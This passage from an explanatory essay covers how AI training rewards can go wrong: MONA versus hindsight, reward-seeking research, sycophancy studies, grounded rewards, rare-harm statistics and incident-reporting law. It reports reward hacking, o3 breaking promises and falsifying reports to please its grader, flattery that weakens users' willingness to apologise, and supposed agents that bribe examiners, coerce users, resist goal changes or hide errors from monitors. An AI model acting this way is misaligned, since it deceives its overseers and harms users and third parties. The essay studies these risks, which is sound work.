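Hindsight is the better choice when the system can't affect how anyone records the outcome, the result shows soon, and the rater lacked information the system had. Buying a product and following directions to an address are good examples. MONA is the better choice when a system acts over many steps, can reach the records or the people who keep them, and takes steps an expert can judge in advance, as an agent managing a company's accounts does. For a tutor, which falls between these cases, a developer could use hindsight for grades from an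 outside exam board and teachers' forecasts for anything the tutor itself records, such as homework marks or a student's stated confidence.

Training on an overseer's forecasts can rule out good strategies that the overseer undervalues. An overseer who underrates hints will train a tutor that seldom gives them, even if exams show that hints work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would have marked it down, so training with MONA would probably never have produced it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can't yet do much harm with plans that people fail to understand. The case for using it gets stronger as agents become more capable and handle longer tasks.

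Developers can also choose a middle option. In the grid task, agents with poor forecasts had to optimize several steps ahead to do well, but for some range of steps they still solved the task without blocking the camera. A developer could similarly reward a coding agent for what happens in the next few steps and rely on a reviewer's judgment for anything later.

A developer can compromise by training with forecasts and using real outcomes only to check them. This works as long as the developer investigates the cause when forecasts and outcomes disagree. If the developer instead trains twenty versions with MONA and releases the one with the best recorded outcomes, the selection rewards any version that happens to influence the record, as the outer process did in Krueger's experiments. Choosing among twenty versions exerts far less pressure than millions of training updates, but the pressure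 accumulates over repeated releases.

### Does training produce models that want approval?

Nothing in the argument so far depends on a model knowing that a reward exists. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn a high reward. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. A model that considers faking a test result, concludes that a grader would catch it and writes honest code is reward-seeking without hacking. Composer's broken tool calls are hacking, but Cursor's account doesn't establish whether Composer reasoned about the reward. Turner's distinction between reward as reinforcer and reward as goal implies that training could have reinforced the calls either way.

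Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that acts to please its grader behaves the same as one that acts to help whenever the grader rewards help. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another; in the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If each copy then writes in the style it associates with the grader, its beliefs about the grader are driving its behavior.

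The documents have to describe what both the grader and the users prefer. In early trials that described only one party's preferences, models assumed that the other shared them, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please users. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and act on what it thought the testers wanted.

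Højmark and colleagues validated the method by training three models, each to please a different known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party nearly every time. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

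They then examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, though the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main tests. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behavior changed comparatively little.

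The starkest result was about honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and about 68 late. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late model mostly followed the grader over its developer. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Deliberate training in reward hacking had an even clearer effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Its average shift toward what the grader rewarded on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage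 points.

These results come from one company's run without safety training, and the size of the effect depends on how well a model absorbs the documents. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, but did not find it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The difference in results might come from the model or from how it was trained.

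Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, examines more broadly why any trait becomes more common during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

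Suppose a training run multiplies the weight of a strategy that earns reward throughout by 160,000. A local trick starts with a weight of 0.1 but works in only one environment, while working out what the grader rewards starts with a weight of one in a million but works in all of them.

| Environments sharing the run | Final weight of a local trick | Final weight of seeking reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 0.16 |
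| 10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

When a model trains in 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets a hundredth of the practice, and a strategy that works in all of them overtakes it. Training on consequences would be extremely varied, since every user brings a different task and reacts differently. Pursuing whatever the developer records works across all those cases, but so does actually helping people, so variety alone doesn't determine which one the model learns. The developer can make helping more likely by making the record hard to influence.

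*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, includes the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. The concern is strongest for a model that seeks its overseers' approval now in order to achieve something else later, because further training might change only its predictions about what they check. Even a model that pursues only a high score would be a problem for training on outcomes. If Cursor checked edits for a week, such a model would have no incentive to write code that still worked the week after.

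## Whose outcomes count, and what may be risked to learn them

A developer who has made an outcome measure hard to game still has to decide what it should measure. Suppose a student quarrels with a classmate over a shared project, having done less than half the work, and describes the quarrel to a chatbot. The chatbot can agree that the classmate is being unfair, or it can suggest why the classmate might be angry. Agreement feels good this week, but over the next year it costs the student a friend, and the classmate never gets an apology. Imagine that the developer knows all this and scores it as follows:

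| | Chatbot agrees | Chatbot challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Student, this week | +3 | −1 |
| Student, a year later | −1 | +1 |
| Classmate | −3 | +1 |

If only the student's outcome this week counts, agreeing scores higher than challenging, by 3 to −1. Agreeing still scores higher, by 2 to 0, when the student's later outcome is added. Challenging scores higher, by 1 to −1, only when the classmate counts too. More data about the quarrel can't settle whether the developer should count the classmate, or how much next year should matter compared with this week.

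### What flattery does to other people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models of the GPT-4o generation took the user's side in response to 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behavior. The models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's actions 51 percent of the time. The Decoder quotes a case in which someone had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable."

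Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent higher on being in the right and about 10 percent lower on willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in a conflict, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after flattering replies, compared with 75 percent after critical ones.

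Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. Training on those ratings would reward a chatbot for making its users less likely to apologize. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't reduce its influence on them.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the gap may arise because criticism made people more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared flattering and neutral chatbots in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Among 1,099 people, one flattering conversation neither increased blame of the other person nor made participants worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues also mostly measured what people intended to do, and didn't find out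 whether they reconciled.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find an effect over a longer period. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Afterward, those with the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. Throughout the three weeks, they rated their chatbot as more helpful and more understanding. A developer who asked users to rate the chatbot after three weeks would therefore still have favored flattery, and would have found the harm only by asking about their interactions with other people.

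Changing the question can also change which reply people prefer. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users favored replies from ordinary models over those from versions retrained with DPO when asked only for their immediate preference. They chose the retrained versions more often when asked to consider self-discovery as well, though not significantly more than half the time.

### Over what period, for whom and in what role

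In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson and colleagues argue that training on ratings settles three questions by default:

- When: success is whatever the user likes at the end of a reply. A developer could instead measure regret, clarity or progress toward a goal weeks later.
- Who: only the current user counts. A developer could add limits on harm to others and check whether the assistant affirms some groups and challenges others.
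- How: the assistant complies unless a safety rule intervenes. Users could instead pick a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that helps them think, or a coach that challenges them.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained for long-term well-being. In the student's quarrel with a classmate, a coach might raise the classmate's side and explain that it did so because the student wants to keep the friendship. The student could overrule the coach or change modes.

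The paper describes three kinds of training signal for such a mode, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as how much people regret what they did. It can catch harms that ratings of single replies miss. For example, telling someone once that a silent love interest is probably just busy is harmless, but weeks of such reassurance can delay an honest look at the relationship. Anderson and colleagues would use follow-up questions for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers had validated them.

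One objection is that this is paternalistic, since a company would be training its chatbot to tell people what is good for them. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can override it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit them. The override protects the student, but the classmate has no say if the student wants to hear that the classmate is unfair and switches the coach off. Protecting the classmate would require limits on harm to others that apply in every mode and that users can't opt out of.

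People also disagree about what well-being is. Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, a broader measure of flourishing, without committing to one theory. But the choice of questionnaire can decide the result. A student who moves from an easy course to a hard one may feel more accomplished but less satisfied for a year, so a coach who encouraged the move would succeed on a measure of accomplishment and fail on a measure of satisfaction. Users could choose the measure themselves, though a chatbot they have used for years may have changed what they care about.

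Commercial incentives are a harder problem. Companies that charge by usage, or that aim to retain users, earn less if good advice leads people to use the chatbot less. A company could offer the new mode alongside its existing popular one, but it would have little reason to promote it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabeled chatbots, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. People who would benefit most from a coach may be especially unlikely to choose one.

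Some would leave the training unchanged and add coaching through the product's design, which is quicker to change. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep undermining that design. They want providers to disclose what each mode is optimized for, which would at least let users and auditors compare a coaching mode's behavior with its description.

### Rewards from measured effects

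In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a much larger change, in which agents learn over months or years from grounded rewards. These are signals that come from the environment, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People's reports, such as whether a cake tasted good, also count if they come after the outcome. Silver and Sutton object to training on "human prejudgement," meaning ratings given before the consequences are known, because it rules out strategies that raters don't appreciate.

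Since no single measure captures what every user wants, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. In its simplest form, it would be a weighted sum of measured quantities m:

$$r = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_k m_k$$

Learning then happens at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to raise r, and at the upper level, users' feedback changes the weights w. If a user asks to get fitter and the reward counts only steps, the agent might recommend long walks before dawn. When the user complains of exhaustion, that feedback changes the weights so that sleep also counts. A little human feedback could thus direct a lot of automatic learning. Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct bad rewards gradually by trial and error, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment."

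Silver is now pursuing this direction commercially. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his company is valued at $5 billion and hopes to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

The upper level still depends on what users say they like. If flattery keeps them satisfied for weeks, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, their feedback will favor the weights that produce it. The classmate in the quarrel has no influence at either level unless the developer gives them some.

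### What would the agent want?

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the proposal leaves open what goals a powerful agent would develop. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam result could bribe or threaten the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force the user to give positive feedback.

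Byrnes imagines the upper level setting weights for a hundred different measures. If every combination leads to dangerous behavior when a capable agent pursues it, choosing among them more skillfully doesn't help. Gradual correction also requires the agent to accept correction, but an agent whose goal is to get the user to take more steps has a reason to stop the user from changing that goal.

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models have this problem to the same degree, because they get most of their behavior from human text. People are usually kind partly because of innate social drives. An agent trained almost entirely on measured effects would have neither source of kindness. Byrnes thinks a reward function that produces real concern for people probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

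The argument is strongest for agents that can act widely in the world and influence how they are measured. A tutor that can only send text to a student has few ways to coerce an exam board. Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's goal also weakens the examples, because the agent might not care about the tracker. But that wouldn't reassure Byrnes, since the developer still wouldn't know what the agent did care about.

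Silver has given two partial answers. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says a system that responded to people's distress would change course before it covered the world in paperclips, but adds that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he says simulations will show how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. However, the agent may act differently outside the simulation. Late in its training, OpenAI's o3 kept or broke its promises largely depending on what it predicted the grader would reward.

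In a talk, Sutton asked whether the threat is a property of AIs or something people project onto systems that "don't even exist yet." Byrnes replies that Silver and Sutton's own paper makes detailed predictions about such systems by reasoning about how the algorithms work. Byrnes seems right, and the same reasoning should also apply to what goals the agents would have.

### Harms that have to happen first

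Trial and error requires errors. Suppose a coding agent can skip the backup before it changes a database. Skipping saves effort worth 1 each time, but once in 10,000 times it destroys a customer's records, at a cost of 100,000. On average, skipping gains 1 and loses 10, so the agent should never do it. But the chance that a batch of 1,000 changes without backups contains no disaster is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

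Nine batches in ten would therefore train the agent to skip backups, and it would learn to make them only from the tenth, after a customer had lost all their data.

Measuring rare harms also exposes people to them. If a harm with probability p hasn't occurred in n conversations, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that p is below about 3/n. Showing that a chatbot causes some grave harm less than once in a million conversations would therefore take about three million conversations without a case. Suppose one chatbot causes the harm once in a million conversations and another twice. By the earlier sample-size formula, telling them apart would take about 24 million conversations with each, and about 70 people would be harmed in the process.

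When harms surface late, a developer can limit them by releasing a model gradually. Say a new version harms one user in every 100,000 conversations, and each harm takes ten days to come to light. At a million conversations a day, about 100 people will have had a conversation that harms them by the time the first reports arrive. If the developer starts with 1 percent of the traffic, the number is about one. A gradual release doesn't help with a catastrophe that a single conversation could cause, such as instructions that let someone start a pandemic. With that kind of risk, the developer can't average over many cases or count on being able to correct the model afterwards.

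Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose skipping a backup corrupts data once in 100 times, and someone notices 99 of every 100 corruptions in time to undo the change. Disasters still occur once in 10,000 times, but a batch of 1,000 now contains about ten corruptions. If the developer penalizes the agent 1,000 for each corruption, whether or not the customer loses anything, the average penalty for skipping is still 10, and almost every batch includes penalties the agent can learn from. To set this penalty, the developer has to know roughly how often corruptions go unnoticed, which can be hard to estimate for disasters that have never happened. The agent also gains a reason to hide corruptions, so the count should come from monitoring that the agent can't alter.

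A simulation lets the agent destroy records as often as it takes to learn, without hurting anyone. But a simulator contains only the failures its builders thought of or its training data describe. A buyer trained on the simulated wholesaler, for example, couldn't learn about a customer reaction the researchers had left out.

The developer can also require a backup before every change. This rule costs 1 per change and protects against even the first disaster. The agent or its developer can learn the rule by reading about other people's accidents. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) criticizes Silver and Sutton for leaving out learning from others through language. Such learning is especially valuable for harms that no one should have to repeat.

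A fixed rule also limits what the developer can learn. If the agent always makes a backup, its logs contain no changes made without one, so the developer can't learn from them whether the rule is needed, even by reweighting them. The developer could test exceptions on database copies that nobody depends on, but there may be no equivalent way to test exceptions that could harm people.

### Experiments on users

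Finding out what an output caused often requires a randomized comparison, which is an experiment on the people who receive it. In the live-chat study by Cheng and colleagues, participants knew they were in a study. The researchers asked about relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). That was considerate, but the study therefore can't show how flattery affects someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

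When a company compares versions of a system on live users, those users may not know about the test. Not telling them seems acceptable when the versions differ only in how they lay out a worked example, but much less so when one version might encourage a person in crisis. A developer who already suspects that one version does harm has more reason to run the test, but is also less entitled to run it without asking users first. The user's consent also doesn't cover everyone affected. When a student agrees to talk to a randomly chosen chatbot, nobody asks a classmate who may be affected by the conversation.

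Asking for consent also changes who answers. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are glad they followed its advice and half regret it. If 40 percent of the glad users agree to a follow-up, but only 10 percent of the others do, 80 percent of the answers will be favorable. Comparing two chatbots doesn't remove this error if one of them makes disappointed users less willing to reply.

Follow-up also intrudes on privacy. To learn how the quarrel ended, a developer has to find out months later whether the two students are still friends. Anderson and colleagues recommend follow-ups that are voluntary and collect as little as possible, and BITE's request to share only the relevant browsing is a practical example. But they also want a well-being mode to look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing dependence. This would require a provider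 to analyze, and probably store, a detailed history of a person's private life. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies already optimize for engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. That is a good argument for checking, but checking requires personal information that a company doesn't need to measure engagement.

Survey researchers have a partial solution, which they developed in the 1960s for sensitive questions. Before answering, each person privately flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second coin choose yes or no. If p is the true share of people who regret taking the advice, the share who say yes is

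$$\frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

If 40 percent say yes, the true share is about 30 percent, but a yes from any one person doesn't prove that they regret anything. The developer can also train on the noisy answers, because the coin flips average out like other random noise. An equally precise estimate takes about 4.6 times as many people as asking directly would. The method protects only the answer, so the original conversation is as revealing as before.

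### Learning from incident reports

Developers can also learn from harm themselves. When someone reports an incident, the developer investigates it and then changes the training, the product or a fixed rule. This is usually much slower than a training update, but one case can be enough to learn from. If a coding agent deletes a customer's database, an investigator with the logs can often establish the cause without running a trial, and the remedy might be to take away the agent's permission to delete databases.

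The method works badly for harms with many possible causes. A student who loses a friend is unlikely to blame a chatbot's sympathy or report it to anyone. Reports also don't show how many people used the system. Twice as many reports could mean that a new version is more dangerous, that it has more users, or that the reporting form is easier to find.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents that the act defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. But developers must also report at least one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its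 developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The act also provides for anonymized annual summaries from 2027, so developers could learn from each other's incidents.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay." Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

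A chatbot that makes millions of people slightly less willing to apologize would probably trigger neither duty. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to recognize sycophancy as a distinct category of harm, and suggest requiring developers to test for it before release. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers repeat the same well-being tests after every major update, to check whether the new version agrees with users more than the last one did.
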